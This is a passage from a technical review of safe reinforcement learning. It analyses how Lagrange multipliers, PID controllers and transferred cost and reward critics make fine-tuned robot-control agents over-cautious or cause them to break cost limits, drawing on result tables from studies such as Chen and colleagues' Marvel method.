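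Another explanation is that BEAR-lag keeps its policy close to the actions in the dataset. If the policy cannot move far enough to bring its predicted cost below the limit, the multiplier keeps growing with little effect. The policy's measured cost of 19, just under the limit of 20, supports this, because an unrestricted agent would normally avoid almost all cost with such a large multiplier.

Much of the mismatch therefore probably comes from the algorithms, although we cannot tell from the two raw values how much is due to scaling. Comparing the weighted sizes of the reward and cost gradients in each algorithm would help to separate the explanations. Either way, a multiplier that was harmless in one algorithm can make another severely over-conservative. Some offline algorithms, such as CPQ, do not provide a multiplier.

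### How long a high multiplier lasts

The standard update lowers an excessive multiplier slowly. With a cost limit of 20 and a step size of 0.01, the multiplier falls by 0.2 per update when the agent incurs no cost. At that rate, going from 1,500 to 0.65 takes about 7,500 updates. With three episodes per update, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the agent would be too cautious for about 22,500 episodes.

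The published step size of 0.0001 would increase the delay to about 750,000 updates. Fine-tuning in BallCircle lasted only 500 updates, enough to lower the multiplier by 1.

Cost cannot go below zero, so the multiplier can fall by at most the step size times the limit per update, but its rise has no such cap. With a limit of 20, an agent with a cost of 100 raises its multiplier four times as fast as an agent with zero cost lowers it. With a limit of 1, the zero-cost agent would take 20 times as long to lower the multiplier by the same amount, and with a limit of zero, the multiplier would never fall.

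A larger step size shortens the delay, but Stooke and colleagues found that very large steps made the multiplier swing between extremes, which lowered the agent's long-term return.

### Starting from zero

Developers can avoid the delay by discarding the old multiplier and starting from zero, but the agent may then break the limit while the new multiplier grows. Chen and colleagues compared starting from zero with starting from values they had found by trial and error, 0.65 for BallCircle and 0.5 for CarRun, where a simulated car must drive fast within safety limits. Both versions used the standard update after value pre-alignment of the critics. The trial-and-error values kept cost under control, while starting from zero led to substantial violations and slower learning.

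Without pre-alignment, a good initial multiplier still helped, but the agents did not reach the best results. The right multiplier cannot correct a critic's wrong estimates of which actions are costly. Chen and colleagues did not report a run that started from 1,500, so their experiments show the harm from a multiplier that is too low more directly than the harm from one that is too high.

A newer method restarts at zero for every task but adjusts quickly. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, use a policy with fixed parameters that adapts to an unseen task by taking its record of earlier episodes as input. A multiplier makes actions with a high predicted immediate cost less likely. After each episode, the method changes it by

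λ_max × (observed cost − budget) / (largest budget)

and keeps the result between 0 and λ_max. If the budget is half the largest one, two cost-free episodes are enough to bring the multiplier from its maximum to zero.

The maximum multiplier still has to suit the environment. Kwon and colleagues chose the largest value they tested on training tasks that kept the return above 75% of the return without a penalty. It ranged from 1 in a grid world to 30 for a simulated four-legged robot, even though they had already scaled the costs by their spread in each environment. These multipliers shift action probabilities directly, so they can't be compared with the rewards per unit of cost discussed above.

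In tests on unseen tasks, the method had a lower average cost than the same kind of policy without the adjustment in all five environments. Its final return was also lower in four of them, by 5 to 7% in three and by about 18% for the four-legged robot. For that robot, average cost was even lower when the researchers held the multiplier at zero, so most of the safety gain could not have come from the multiplier.

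### PID control

Stooke and colleagues treat the multiplier as the output of a controller. The standard update corresponds to integral control, which responds to the sum of past errors and so reacts late. The multiplier keeps rising while cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as cost falls back to the limit. Cost then drops well below the limit, and the agent is too cautious until the multiplier comes down.

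Their alternative is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. At each update, with measured cost C and limit d, the algorithm computes

- the current error, Δ = C − d
- the accumulated error, I ← max(0, I + Δ)
- the latest increase in cost, ∂ = max(0, C − C_previous)
- the multiplier, λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

The gains K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of the proportional, integral and derivative terms. The proportional term raises the multiplier when the current cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. The derivative term raises the multiplier when cost is rising, even below the limit, and does nothing when cost falls. With K_P and K_D at zero, only the standard integral update remains.

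For example, suppose the cost limit is 20, the proportional, integral and derivative gains are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.02, and the accumulated error starts at zero. If cost rises from 50 to 60, the error is 40 and the multiplier is 2 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.6. Integral control alone would give 0.4. If cost then drops to 15, the error is −5 and the accumulated error is 35, so the multiplier falls to −0.25 + 0.35 = 0.1. Integral control alone would give 0.35. The PID controller therefore raises the multiplier more during the violation and lowers it sooner afterwards.

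In a task where a simulated four-legged robot has to press buttons, adding the proportional term damped the swings in cost and kept returns good. The term also reduced total violations in four environments over a wide range of integral gains.

PID control is slow to reduce a multiplier of 1,500 if developers load it into the integral term. With a cost of zero and the gains above, the proportional term subtracts only 1, and the integral term still falls by 0.2 per update. Stooke and colleagues' algorithm starts the accumulated error at zero, so its advantage after transfer is building a new multiplier quickly.

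The integral term can also grow too large within the target task. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that it usually rises rapidly when the constraint is tight and the initial policy is unsafe. The paper replaces the sum of past errors with a weighted average, so that old violations count for less over time. However, the average also shrinks when cost stays exactly at the limit, even if keeping it there requires a positive multiplier. Sustaining the penalty may then require a small persistent violation.

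*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates the overall disturbance acting on the cost and compensates for it. The standard and PID multiplier updates can be written as special cases of this controller. The paper reports fewer oscillations in simulation and leaves tests on physical robots to future work.

### Adaptive PID control

Chen and colleagues adapted PID control for fine-tuning, during which cost can rise sharply as the agent leaves familiar behaviour. Their controller smooths the noisy cost measurements. The proportional term uses a running average of the error, and the derivative term compares the smoothed cost with its value several updates earlier. The integral term adds K_I times the current error at each update and cannot fall below zero.

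The controller then adjusts its own gains. If c̄ is the average of recent smoothed costs and σ their standard deviation, the rules are

K_P ← K_P × (1 + 0.05 × (c̄ − d)/c̄)

K_D ← K_D × (1 + 0.05 × σ/c̄)

with the same rule for K_I as for K_P. If average cost is 40 and the limit is 20, K_P and K_I grow by 2.5% per update, so the controller responds more strongly. If average cost is 10, they shrink by 5%, which is meant to prevent overreaction. K_D grows when cost fluctuates and never shrinks. Each gain stays between a tenth of its initial value and ten times that value.

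These rules slow the recovery of an agent that is already too cautious. At an average cost of 5 and a limit of 20, K_P and K_I shrink by 15% per update and reach their minimum after about 15 updates. The integral term keeps what it has already accumulated, so a smaller K_I only slows the removal of any excess. Removing an excess of 0.1 would take about 670 updates at the published initial K_I of 0.00001, but about 6,700 at the minimum. The design suits an agent that starts with a low multiplier and breaks the limit, but not one that inherits a high multiplier.

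Except where noted, every version in the ablation used value pre-alignment. Cost took much longer to fall with the standard multiplier update. Plain PID control kept average cost close to the limit, but individual measurements often far exceeded it. Adaptive PID control gave steadier costs, as well as better rewards in CarCircle (a driving task) and HalfCheetah (a running task). With adaptive control but no pre-alignment, agents did little better than with an ordinary warm start.

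The adaptive version was less sensitive to its initial settings. Plain PID control performed poorly with gains from an open-source library, and letting those gains adapt improved both reward and stability. The formulas above use 0.05 for each of the three adaptation rates, but varying the rates between 0.01 and 0.5 made little difference by the end of training.

The gains of a PID controller can be as task-specific as the multiplier itself. Stooke and colleagues note that if rewards become ten times larger, all three gains must grow tenfold to produce the same learning. Spoor and colleagues used the same PID gains throughout and found that no update rule was best everywhere. In the goal task with a cost limit of 10, plain updating gave a cost of 9.06 and PID control gave 27.47. In a box-pushing task with a limit of 25, PID control had a higher return (5.49 against 4.38) and a lower cost (20.36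 against 25.35).

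## Performance losses measured in transfer experiments

In theory, a pessimistic critic or an excessive multiplier can lower reward. Researchers have measured the loss in practice by comparing agents that reuse earlier training with agents trained from scratch. Some transferred agents gave up most of the available reward, while others broke the cost limit or did better than the agents trained from scratch.

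### Warm starts against training from scratch

The most detailed figures come from Chen and colleagues, who posted their study in 2024 and revised it in 2026. They trained a policy, a reward critic and a cost critic offline with CPQ, then continued training online with SAC-lag. The warm-started agent began online training with all three networks unchanged, a second agent learned online from scratch, and a third used Marvel, the researchers' corrected method, which adds value pre-alignment and adaptive PID control.

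The cost limit was 20 in every task, and the results are averages over five training runs. Online training lasted 500 updates in most tasks and 4,000 in AntCircle and HalfCheetah. The table gives reward and cost after a fifth of the online training ("early") and at the end. In the last two rows, the offline algorithm is BEAR-lag instead of CPQ.

| Task | Offline policy | Warm start, early | Warm start, end | From scratch, early | From scratch, end | Marvel, end |
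|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166.0 / 11.0 | 54.7 / 0.0 | 176.6 / 18.5 | 170.8 / 88.9 | 241.7 / 10.9 | 603.9 / 19.8 |
| BallRun | 262.0 / 3.0 | 346.3 / 22.1 | 132.2 / 23.0 | 1055.9 / 75.4 | 315.2 / 5.6 | 306.6 / 5.5 |
| CarCircle | 265.0 / 14.0 | 73.2 / 71.1 | 141.6 / 24.1 | 49.1 / 16.4 | 115.2 / 12.7 | 341.3 / 19.5 |
| CarRun | 544.0 / 72.0 | 383.9 / 64.4 | 391.4 / 16.9 | 337.1 / 74.3 | 293.5 / 7.2 | 547.5 / 18.2 |
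| AntCircle | 4.0 / 39.0 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 1.3 / 0.0 | 1.2 / 0.0 | 1.5 / 0.0 | 5.6 / 0.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 113.0 / 17.0 | 1695.9 / 180.5 | 974.1 / 15.4 | 39.3 / 0.0 | 1074.3 / 28.8 | 1544.8 / 20.0 |
| BallCircle (BEAR-lag) | 394.0 / 19.0 | 174.5 / 101.9 | 440.2 / 100.0 | 170.8 / 88.9 | 241.7 / 10.9 | 552.3 / 15.2 |
| CarRun (BEAR-lag) | 270.0 / 17.0 | 398.7 / 38.1 | 204.6 / 50.1 | 337.1 / 74.3 | 293.5 / 7.2 | 510.5 / 19.2 |

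BallCircle with CPQ is the clearest case of over-conservatism. After 100 updates, the warm-started agent had lost two thirds of the offline policy's reward and incurred no cost. The agent trained from scratch earned 116 more reward, but its cost was over four times the limit, so the gap between them does not measure over-conservatism. Marvel is a better comparison because it stayed within the limit, earning 580.3 at a cost of 19.2 after the same 100 updates. At least that much reward was therefore achievable within the limit, and the warm-started agent earned less than a tenth of it.

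Excess caution explains less of the performance loss by the end of training. The warm-started agent earned a reward of only 176.6 at a cost of 18.5, close to its limit of 20, while the agent trained from scratch earned 241.7 at a cost of 10.9. The warm-started agent was therefore not too cautious overall, although it may still have avoided the actions that earn the most reward. The caution lasted longer with SO2, a method from ordinary reinforcement learning that updates the critics more often and adds noise to actions. Chen and colleagues adapted SO2 to use a cost limit, and in BallCircle it finished with a reward of 58.4 at a cost of 2.0.

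### Warm starts that broke the limit

In several other tasks, the warm start led to costs above the limit. The offline policies for CarCircle and HalfCheetah were within the limit, but the agents had costs of 71.1 and 180.5 early in fine-tuning. In CarRun, the offline policy already had a cost of 72.0, so the agent inherited its early violations. The BallRun agent ended with half of its offline reward, and its cost rose slightly above the limit.

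In BallCircle, pretraining with BEAR-lag instead of CPQ reversed the result, although the task, online algorithm and cost limit were unchanged. The warm-started agent had a cost of about 100 both early in training and at the end, five times the limit. The difference may arise because CPQ deliberately raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions, while BEAR-lag adds a multiplier to an offline algorithm that was not designed for safety.

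In AntCircle, the transferred agent had almost no reward and no cost, but this poor performance cannot be attributed to transfer because the agent trained from scratch did equally badly. Such results could reflect either extreme caution or a failure to learn anything useful. Higher rewards were possible in this task, at least outside the cost limit. A sequence model that Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned earned 161.2 at a cost of 36.4.

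The warm-started agent and the agent trained from scratch both finished within the limit in only three of the eight rows. The warm-started agent earned 27% less reward than the other in BallCircle and 33% more in CarRun, and both earned almost none in AntCircle. In the other five rows, at least one of the two rewards came from a policy that violated the constraint.

Training from scratch is also a weak baseline here because the online phase was short. The 500 updates in BallCircle, at 600 interactions each, total 300,000 interactions. A standard library trains the same algorithm on this task for 1.5 million interactions and gets better results. A warm start can therefore beat training from scratch and still fall well short of the best safe policy.

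Five runs per method is reasonable. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found in *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, that confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five runs and only slowly after that. But the table gives averages without any measure of spread, so small differences between them mean little.

### Whether the cost critic caused the loss in BallCircle

Chen and colleagues attribute the stalled warm start to errors in the cost critic, but these errors can affect the policy only if the multiplier is above zero. According to the appendix, the ordinary warm start begins with a multiplier of zero. The offline policy's cost was below the limit, and the researchers report that cost stayed far below it for a long time after fine-tuning began. Under the standard update, the multiplier would then have stayed at zero, and the cost critic's errors would not have affected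 the policy.

The paper's main text states that all the baselines had adaptive PID control, but its appendix states that the warm start did not. The discrepancy makes little difference to the argument, since adaptive PID control with the published gains also keeps the multiplier at or near zero while cost is far below the limit.

The reward critic is a more likely cause, and it may carry CPQ's pessimism in a less visible form. When CPQ trains this critic, it counts the value of the next action only if that action's predicted cost is below the limit d:

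target = r + γ E[1(Q_c(s′, a′) < d) Q(s′, a′)]

The indicator 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the cost limit is 20 and the next action has a reward value of 90 and a true future cost of 10, but the cost critic predicts 30. The target then includes 0 for that action instead of 90, so the reward critic assigns a low value to the path leading to it. During fine-tuning, the agent avoids that path even with no penalty on cost, so lowering the multiplier cannot help.

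This account is inferred from the formulas, but it fits the ablation by Chen and colleagues, in which re-estimating only the cost critic did not end the stall. It also fits results outside safe reinforcement learning, where a warm start can stall even though the task has no cost. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that long training on offline data leaves a systematic bias in an ordinary reward critic, which can hinder later online learning. Its remedy is to discard the old critic and briefly train a new one on the offline data before going online.

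### A safety critic on harder versions of a task

Chen and colleagues used the same task offline and online, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues transferred SQRL to a different task in their 2020 tests. They compared it with an unconstrained agent that had also trained on the source task.

The safety critic helped most in quadruped walking, where the target task required a higher speed. The SQRL agent fell about 5% of the time while learning, compared with about three times as often for the unconstrained agent. SQRL also learned faster and more steadily. A fall ends the episode, so avoiding falls also increases total reward in this task.

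The researchers called SQRL overly cautious in the cube rotation task because it dropped the cube less often than any other method but earned less reward than the unconstrained agent. A simulated five-fingered hand first learned to rotate a cube by a quarter turn in four directions, and the target task added an eighth of a turn. The extra rotation may have moved the cube into positions that were rare in the source data, forcing the critic to extrapolate. The researchers did not test this explanation.

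In the navigation task with the bridge between two lava pits, the agent took a detour at a threshold of 0.05 but not at 0.2. The detour is over-conservative only if the bridge is safe enough for the target task. If an agent falls off the bridge 10% of the time, for example, the detour is necessary when the task permits a 5% risk but not when it permits 20%. The researchers report the route taken at each threshold but not how often agents fell on each route, so the test shows that a strict threshold can slow the agent down, but not that the detour was unnecessary.

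### Constraints from the Ant robot

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Malik, Anwar and colleagues, tested the transfer of a constraint model without the policy. The source robot was Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that earns reward for moving away from its starting point. The true constraint forbade every position more than 3 units behind the start. The researchers inferred this constraint from expert demonstrations, then used it to train Ant-Broken, which is Ant with two legs disabled, and Point, a simple robot that earns reward for circling the start at a distance of 10 units.

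The researchers compared their inference method with two baselines, an ordinary classifier trained to separate expert behaviour from unconstrained behaviour and an adaptation of a well-known imitation-learning method. In both target tasks, their method performed as well as an expert that knew the true constraint. Both baselines reached zero cost but received less reward than an agent trained with no constraint.

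The test environment ended an episode at the first violation, so the unconstrained agent lost all the reward it would have earned after crossing the boundary. Even so, the agents with the baseline constraints did worse. The researchers conclude that the baselines had forbidden too many states and actions. The imitation-based baseline had matched their own method on the source robot, so its results there did not reveal the problem.

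The experiment tested a fairly easy kind of transfer because the true constraint depended only on position. For Point, the researchers also trained the constraint model on position alone. Such a model cannot represent a stopping distance that changes with speed, so it avoids much of the problem with backward reachable tubes. The baselines' losses came from overly broad constraints, and transfer to a robot with different brakes could cause further losses.

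### Instinct networks

Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, also transferred a safety component to a new policy, and lost little reward. Their "instinct" is a second network that takes the robot's observations and the policy's proposed action as input. It outputs an action of its own and a number m between 0 and 1. The robot then executes

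m × (policy's action) + (1 − m) × (instinct's action)

At m = 1 the policy has full control. The source task was driving to a goal among hazards. To train the instinct, the researchers paired it with a fixed policy that had learned to reach the goal in a world without hazards and therefore drove into them often. The instinct's reward at each step was

(1 − hH) × m × r × D

where r is progress toward the goal, h is 1 inside a hazard and 0 elsewhere, and H and D are constants that the researchers set to 100 and 15. Since the reward is proportional to m, the instinct loses reward whenever it overrides a policy that is making safe progress. Suppose a step makes progress but has a probability p of ending in a hazard. Its expected reward is proportional to m(1 − 100p), so, looking only at that step, intervening pays if p is above 1%. A larger H would lower this level and make the instinct more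 cautious.

Grbic and Risi then combined the trained instinct with an untrained policy on two new tasks that used the same robot and the same kind of hazards. In the first, the robot had to press the correct one of four buttons. Over 300 rounds of training with 215 episodes each, the median number of collisions was 608, or fewer than one per hundred episodes. A new policy without an instinct and a policy pretrained on the source task both led to far more collisions. The final reward was slightly lower with the instinct because the robot moved more carefully. Hazards could also block its way to the button and leave it unable to move.

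In the second task, the robot had to push a box to a goal, and its median reward was similar to that of the other agents. Caution had little effect on reward because all the hazards lay on one side of the map and the box and goal on the other. Once past the hazards, the robot could push the box without interference from the instinct.

### Reusing policies instead of safety estimates

Zhang, Wu and Boulet (2023), in *Adaptive Aggregation for Safety-Critical Control*, transferred policies between tasks with different dynamics, such as different robot masses and top speeds. In each state, an attention network weights the actions of four source policies and of a new policy that learns alongside them. In a task where a robot runs in a circle within set boundaries, the method earned a reward of 135 after 250,000 steps and 145 after 500,000, compared with 86 and 125 for training from scratch. When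 all four source policies were poor, it earned 85 and 126 at the same points, almost the same as training from scratch. The method also had fewer safety violations than competing methods.

Part of the safety came from a safeguard that switches to a backup policy when the proposed action's predicted risk exceeds the backup's by a set margin. In the circle task, the backup simply brakes and the margin is 0.08. This relative test is less sensitive to uniform pessimism. If a critic overestimates every risk by 0.3, the difference between the two predictions stays the same, whereas a fixed threshold of 0.08 would reject every action. However, the safeguard permits a very risky action if the backup is nearly as risky. The safeguard was trained on data collected in the target task, so the experiment does not show how well a transferred cost critic would work.

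A cautious policy can also serve as a fallback. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts with a conservative policy learned from a simulator or offline data and trains a second policy to improve on it. The agent follows the new policy while the cost so far, plus a pessimistic forecast of the cost under the old policy, stays below the limit, and otherwise switches back to the old one. For example, if the cost so far is 6 and the forecast is 10, the total of 16 is below a limit of 20, so the agent can keep exploring. In standard simulated tasks, the method outperformed other safe exploration algorithms in both safety and reward. Its safety guarantee requires the old policy to satisfy the constraint under the target task's true dynamics.

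*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) also limits the old policy's influence, in this case for automated lane changes. A teacher policy guides the new one strongly when the safety multiplier is high, and less as the agent gets better at meeting the constraint. The method reduced safety costs while keeping task efficiency competitive.

### Separating the safety component from the policy

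Chen and colleagues reused the policy and the reward critic along with the cost critic, so their warm-start results cannot show how much reward was lost because of the cost critic. The SQRL comparison isolates the safety critic's effect somewhat better, since both agents started with a pretrained policy. But SQRL's policy had trained alongside the safety critic and may have been more cautious before the target task began.

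The Ant and instinct experiments isolate the safety component better because the target policies were new. Some components in these experiments may have transferred well because their training discouraged unnecessary restrictions. The instinct's reward discouraged needless intervention, and Malik, Anwar and colleagues added a term to their training objective that favoured the smallest set of constraints that could explain the demonstrations. They describe no such term for the two baselines that forbade too much. Neither study tested its method without this feature, so how much it helped is uncertain.

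A direct test would give several agents the same initial policy and vary only the safety component. Mani and colleagues came close to this when they added their learned safety representations to a transferred policy, and they found that learning became more efficient even when the representations were frozen. For cost critics, the closest test is the ablation in which Chen and colleagues re-estimated the reward and cost critics separately.

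## Re-estimating the cost critic for the target task

The most direct way to correct a transferred critic is to run the old policy many times in the target task and record the resulting rewards and costs. This requires many interactions with the environment, so Chen and colleagues designed value pre-alignment to correct both the reward and cost critics using only the old data, before online training begins.

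### How value pre-alignment works

The method adapts fitted Q evaluation, a standard way of estimating a policy's value from data that other policies collected. It has five steps:

1. Freeze the offline policy π₀ and keep the pretrained critics as a starting point.
2. Draw recorded steps from the old dataset and, for each next state s′, sample an action a′ from π₀.
3. Compute a target for each critic:

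reward target = r + γ(Q(s′, a′) − α log π₀(a′|s′))

cost target = c + γ(Q_c(s′, a′) − α_c log π₀(a′|s′))

4. Move each critic toward its target by reducing the squared error, then repeat from step 2.
5. Start online training with π₀ and the corrected critics, using adaptive PID control for the multiplier.

These targets leave out the inflated costs that CPQ assigns to unfamiliar actions and the cost test in its reward critic. In the earlier example, the action that contributed 0 to the reward target now contributes its full value of 90, whatever the cost critic predicts.

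The terms with α and α_c are new. The average of −log π₀ is the policy's entropy, which is higher when the policy acts more randomly. Chen and colleagues include it to raise the reward estimates, which should encourage exploration, and the cost estimates, which should keep the agent careful. The effect is small. With the published coefficients of 0.001 and 0.0005 and a discount factor of 0.99, an entropy of 5 eventually adds about 0.5 to each reward prediction and 0.25 to each cost prediction. With continuous actions, an almost deterministic policy has negative entropy, so the same terms lower both estimates.

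### The error bound and its coverage assumption

Let Q̂ be the exact value function of π₀, including the entropy term, and let Q₀ be the pretrained critic. Chen and colleagues prove that after K rounds of re-estimation, with high probability,

‖Q_K − Q̂‖ ≤ √(Cε) / (1 − γ) + γᴷ ‖Q₀ − Q̂‖

and the same holds for the cost critic. The double bars denote the root-mean-square error over the states and actions that π₀ visits. The last term is what remains of the pretrained critic's error. With γ = 0.99, 37% of it remains after 100 rounds and 5% after 300. The other term contains ε, the squared error that each round adds because the data are limited and the network cannot fit every target exactly. These errors compound through the factor 1/(1 − γ), like the uniform error b discussed earlier.

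The constant C measures coverage. For every state and action, the proof assumes that

(frequency under π₀) / (frequency in the dataset) ≤ C

If an action makes up 10% of the policy's behaviour but only 0.1% of the data, C is at least 100, and the compounding term is at least ten times as large as it would be with C = 1. If the policy takes an action that is not in the dataset, C is infinite and the bound provides no guarantee.

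The bound is also looser than stated, because the theorem's formula for ε omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ)² that appears in the proof. With γ = 0.99, this factor multiplies the part of ε due to limited data by 10,000, which can make the error bound 100 times as large.

Even a tight bound would leave two causes of over-conservatism. First, the error is averaged over what π₀ does, so a large overestimate for an action that π₀ almost never takes barely changes the average, even though the agent may need that action to improve. Second, Q̂ describes the old policy. On the narrow walkway, re-estimating the critic for the careless policy would confirm that policy's high risk, and the mask would keep blocking the careful policy.

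Re-estimation is also limited when the dynamics change, because Chen and colleagues assume that the old data come from the same environment as the online phase. If the target robot has better brakes, the recorded steps still show the source robot failing to stop. Re-estimation would reproduce the source robot's costs more accurately, but the critic would still be too cautious. Developers would need steps recorded in the target task. A change in the reward alone is easier to handle if they can compute the new reward for the recorded steps, since the transitions and costs stay valid.

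### Rank correlations before and after

To check the corrected critics, Chen and colleagues ran the offline policy ten times from each of many starting states and actions, some from the dataset and others random. They compared the average outcomes with the critics' predictions using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

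| Critic and task | Dataset starts: before → after | Random starts: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, BallCircle | −0.39 → 0.83 | −0.24 → 0.57 |
| Cost, BallCircle | 0.17 → 0.83 | −0.25 → 0.36 |
| Reward, CarRun | −0.51 → 0.83 | −0.11 → −0.01 |
| Cost, CarRun | −0.43 → 0.49 | −0.24 → 0.13 |

On familiar states in BallCircle, the pretrained reward critic tended to rank good outcomes below bad ones, while the cost critic's ranking was weakly correct. Correction helped much less from random starts, where both critics' rankings in CarRun were almost useless after correction.

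Correlation does not measure whether the predictions are the right size, so a critic that overestimates every cost by the same amount still scores 1, even though a mask based on its predictions would block safe actions. The correlation is also computed across different states, so a critic could score well by recognising dangerous states while badly ranking the actions within each state, which is the ranking the policy depends on.

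### Which critic caused the loss in BallCircle

The BallCircle ablation corrected the critics separately. All these runs used adaptive PID control and started from the same offline policy, which had a reward of 166.0 and a cost of 11.0, below the cost limit of 20.

| Critics corrected | Entropy term | Starting critics | Final reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost only | No | Pretrained | 64.1 / 5.3 |
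| Reward only | No | Pretrained | 364.7 / 11.2 |
| Both | No | Pretrained | 511.3 / 16.9 |
| Both | Yes | Pretrained | 603.9 / 19.8 |
| Both | Yes | Fresh | 1.2 / 51.0 |

Correcting only the cost critic left the agent with less reward than either the offline policy or the ordinary warm start, which had ended at 176.6. Correcting only the reward critic gave the agent more than twice the offline policy's reward. This supports the earlier inference that much of the loss came through the reward critic, which CPQ's inflated cost estimates may have distorted.

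The multiplier explains why correcting the cost critic alone made so little difference. As in the stalled warm start, the agent with only this correction stayed well below the limit, so its multiplier should have stayed at or near zero. The derivative term of the PID controller could raise the multiplier when cost increases, but the published gains are too small for this to matter. If cost rises from 5 to 15, the derivative term adds 0.0001 and the proportional term subtracts 0.0005, which leaves the multiplier at zero. Even with the most unfavourable gains the controller allows, the multiplier would be about 0.001, and a predicted cost of 20 would lower an action's score by only 0.02. Chen and colleagues do not report the multiplier during training, so this conclusion is based on their update rule and the measured costs.

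Giving the ordinary warm start a positive initial multiplier helped, which also suggests that the uncorrected cost critic did not cause the stall. A positive multiplier gives that critic more influence, so performance should have dropped if the critic had been the cause.

The cost critic matters more once the reward critic is right. The agent then pursues higher rewards, its cost reaches the limit, and the multiplier rises above zero. With only the reward critic corrected, the agent left 44% of the cost limit unused. Correcting the cost critic as well raised the reward by 147 and used most of the remaining limit. This difference is the experiment's closest measure of the loss from the cost critic itself.

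That figure is uncertain. If the multiplier was zero in both the ordinary warm start and the run with only a corrected cost critic, the two agents were effectively the same, yet their final rewards differed by 112. Differences of this size may therefore be due to chance, even in averages of five runs. The 93 reward that the entropy term appears to add may also be due to chance, especially since the term changes predictions so little and varying its coefficients barely affected final performance. The gap of 301 between correcting only the reward critic and correcting only the cost critic is less likely to be due to chance.

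Leaving the cost critic uncorrected was also unsafe in some tasks. In CarRun, correcting only the reward critic sent cost sharply above the limit. Chen and colleagues explain that the agent neglects cost when it has optimistic reward estimates and overestimates cost. But overestimated costs alone should make an agent more careful. The correlation of −0.43 suggests a simpler explanation. The critic tended to predict low costs where true costs were high, so penalising predicted cost could push the agent toward behaviour with high true costs.

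### Correcting a critic or discarding it

Pretrained critics can rank actions in the wrong order, but replacing them with new ones failed badly in BallCircle. Fresh critics, trained on the old data during pre-alignment, led to a reward of 1.2 at a cost of 51.0. Chen and colleagues argue that an inaccurate critic still holds useful knowledge, and that the few steps of pre-alignment were not enough to relearn it. The error bound is consistent with this, because the starting critic stops mattering only after many rounds.

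*Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* reached the opposite result in August 2026. Its policy first learns only by imitating the dataset, and a fresh critic then warms up on the old data, usually for 10,000 steps. In one task where a robot arm arranges three blocks, discarding the critic raised the final success rate from 30.8% to 98.4% with one base algorithm and from 38.0% to 68.4% with another. A second benchmark, built from human demonstrations, showed no consistent gain, and the success rate on one of its tasks fell from 23.2% to 12.4%.

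Both studies trained fresh critics on old data, so the source of the data does not explain the disagreement. Several other conditions differed.

| | Fresh critics in BallCircle | Critic-Free Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Policy while the critic warms up | Frozen | Usually updated using the critic |
| Online training | 500 policy updates | 1 million environment steps |
| Old data during online training | Not used | Kept in the replay buffer |
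| Term that keeps the policy near the dataset | None | Present with most base algorithms |
| Cost limit | 20 | None |

The frozen policy is one plausible cause. In the paper on Critic-Free Pretraining, longer warm-ups led to worse online performance and lower value estimates when the critic did not guide the policy during the warm-up. The paper's explanation is that the policy remained confined to the dataset's poor actions, so the critic learned their low returns. Pre-alignment likewise evaluates a frozen policy.

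The other differences make a bad critic less harmful in Critic-Free Pretraining. A term that keeps the policy close to the dataset limits the effect of a wrong estimate, and a long online phase leaves time to correct it. The BallCircle agent had neither, and it also had to learn a cost critic accurate enough to keep it within a cost limit. The tasks in Critic-Free Pretraining have no cost constraint. The method's success therefore does not show that developers can safely discard a cost critic.

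A third option is to keep the old critic and add a new one. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, also worked without cost constraints. They run the frozen offline policy for 25,000 steps in the environment and train a new critic on both the old and the new data. The policy then learns from the weighted average

(1 − κ) Q_old + κ Q_new

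where κ typically rises from 0.1 to 0.9, so that influence passes gradually to the new critic. In the two hardest maze tasks, relying only on the old critic gave scores of 46.0 and 52.0, and relying only on the new one gave 41.8 and 49.0. The gradual transition gave 78.2 and 90.6.

How the new critic learns matters as much as the transition. Shin and colleagues use an objective that favors a critic that predicts the new data well after one more training step on the old data. When they instead trained on the sum of the errors on the two datasets, scores in the same mazes fell to 0.0 and 15.2, below the 1.0 and 33.8 reached with no preliminary training.

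The preliminary phase could suit a constrained task because the agent follows only the old policy while the new critic learns. If that policy meets the target task's cost limit, so does the data collection. In BallCircle, 25,000 steps would be 125 episodes, with an average cost of about 11 per episode. But the old policy's data provides little evidence about actions the policy avoids, so a new cost critic could remain wrong about them.

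### The limits of evaluating the old policy

*Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) found that ordinary critic pretraining often gave little benefit over random initialisation. According to the paper, even an accurate pretrained critic may be of little use because pretraining targets the value of the pretrained policy, while fine-tuning converges to the value of a different one. Training several diverse policies and starting the critic's online learning from their pooled experience improved fine-tuning performance by an average factor of 1.26 over ordinary pretraining. The same mismatch applies to value pre-alignment, which also evaluates a single old policy.

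Better coverage may not be enough either. In *SMAC*, de Lara and Shkurti (2026) generated increasingly large and varied datasets with a policy that succeeded 70% of the time. Online training still quickly undid what the agents had learned, even when the data were sufficient to learn an optimal policy. To look for an explanation, they measured the reward along a straight line from the networks' parameters at the end of offline training to those at the end of online training. In tasks where performance dropped at transfer, the line usually passed through a region of low reward. Training need not follow a straight line, and these tasks had no cost limit, but the result suggests that some early drop in performance would remain even if the coverage assumption held.

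### Cost spikes and optimistic estimates

Removing pessimism makes the agent explore, and some of that exploration breaks the cost limit. The entropy term is meant to keep the agent careful by raising its cost estimates, but it cannot help until cost passes the limit and the multiplier rises, because the policy does not use those estimates before then.

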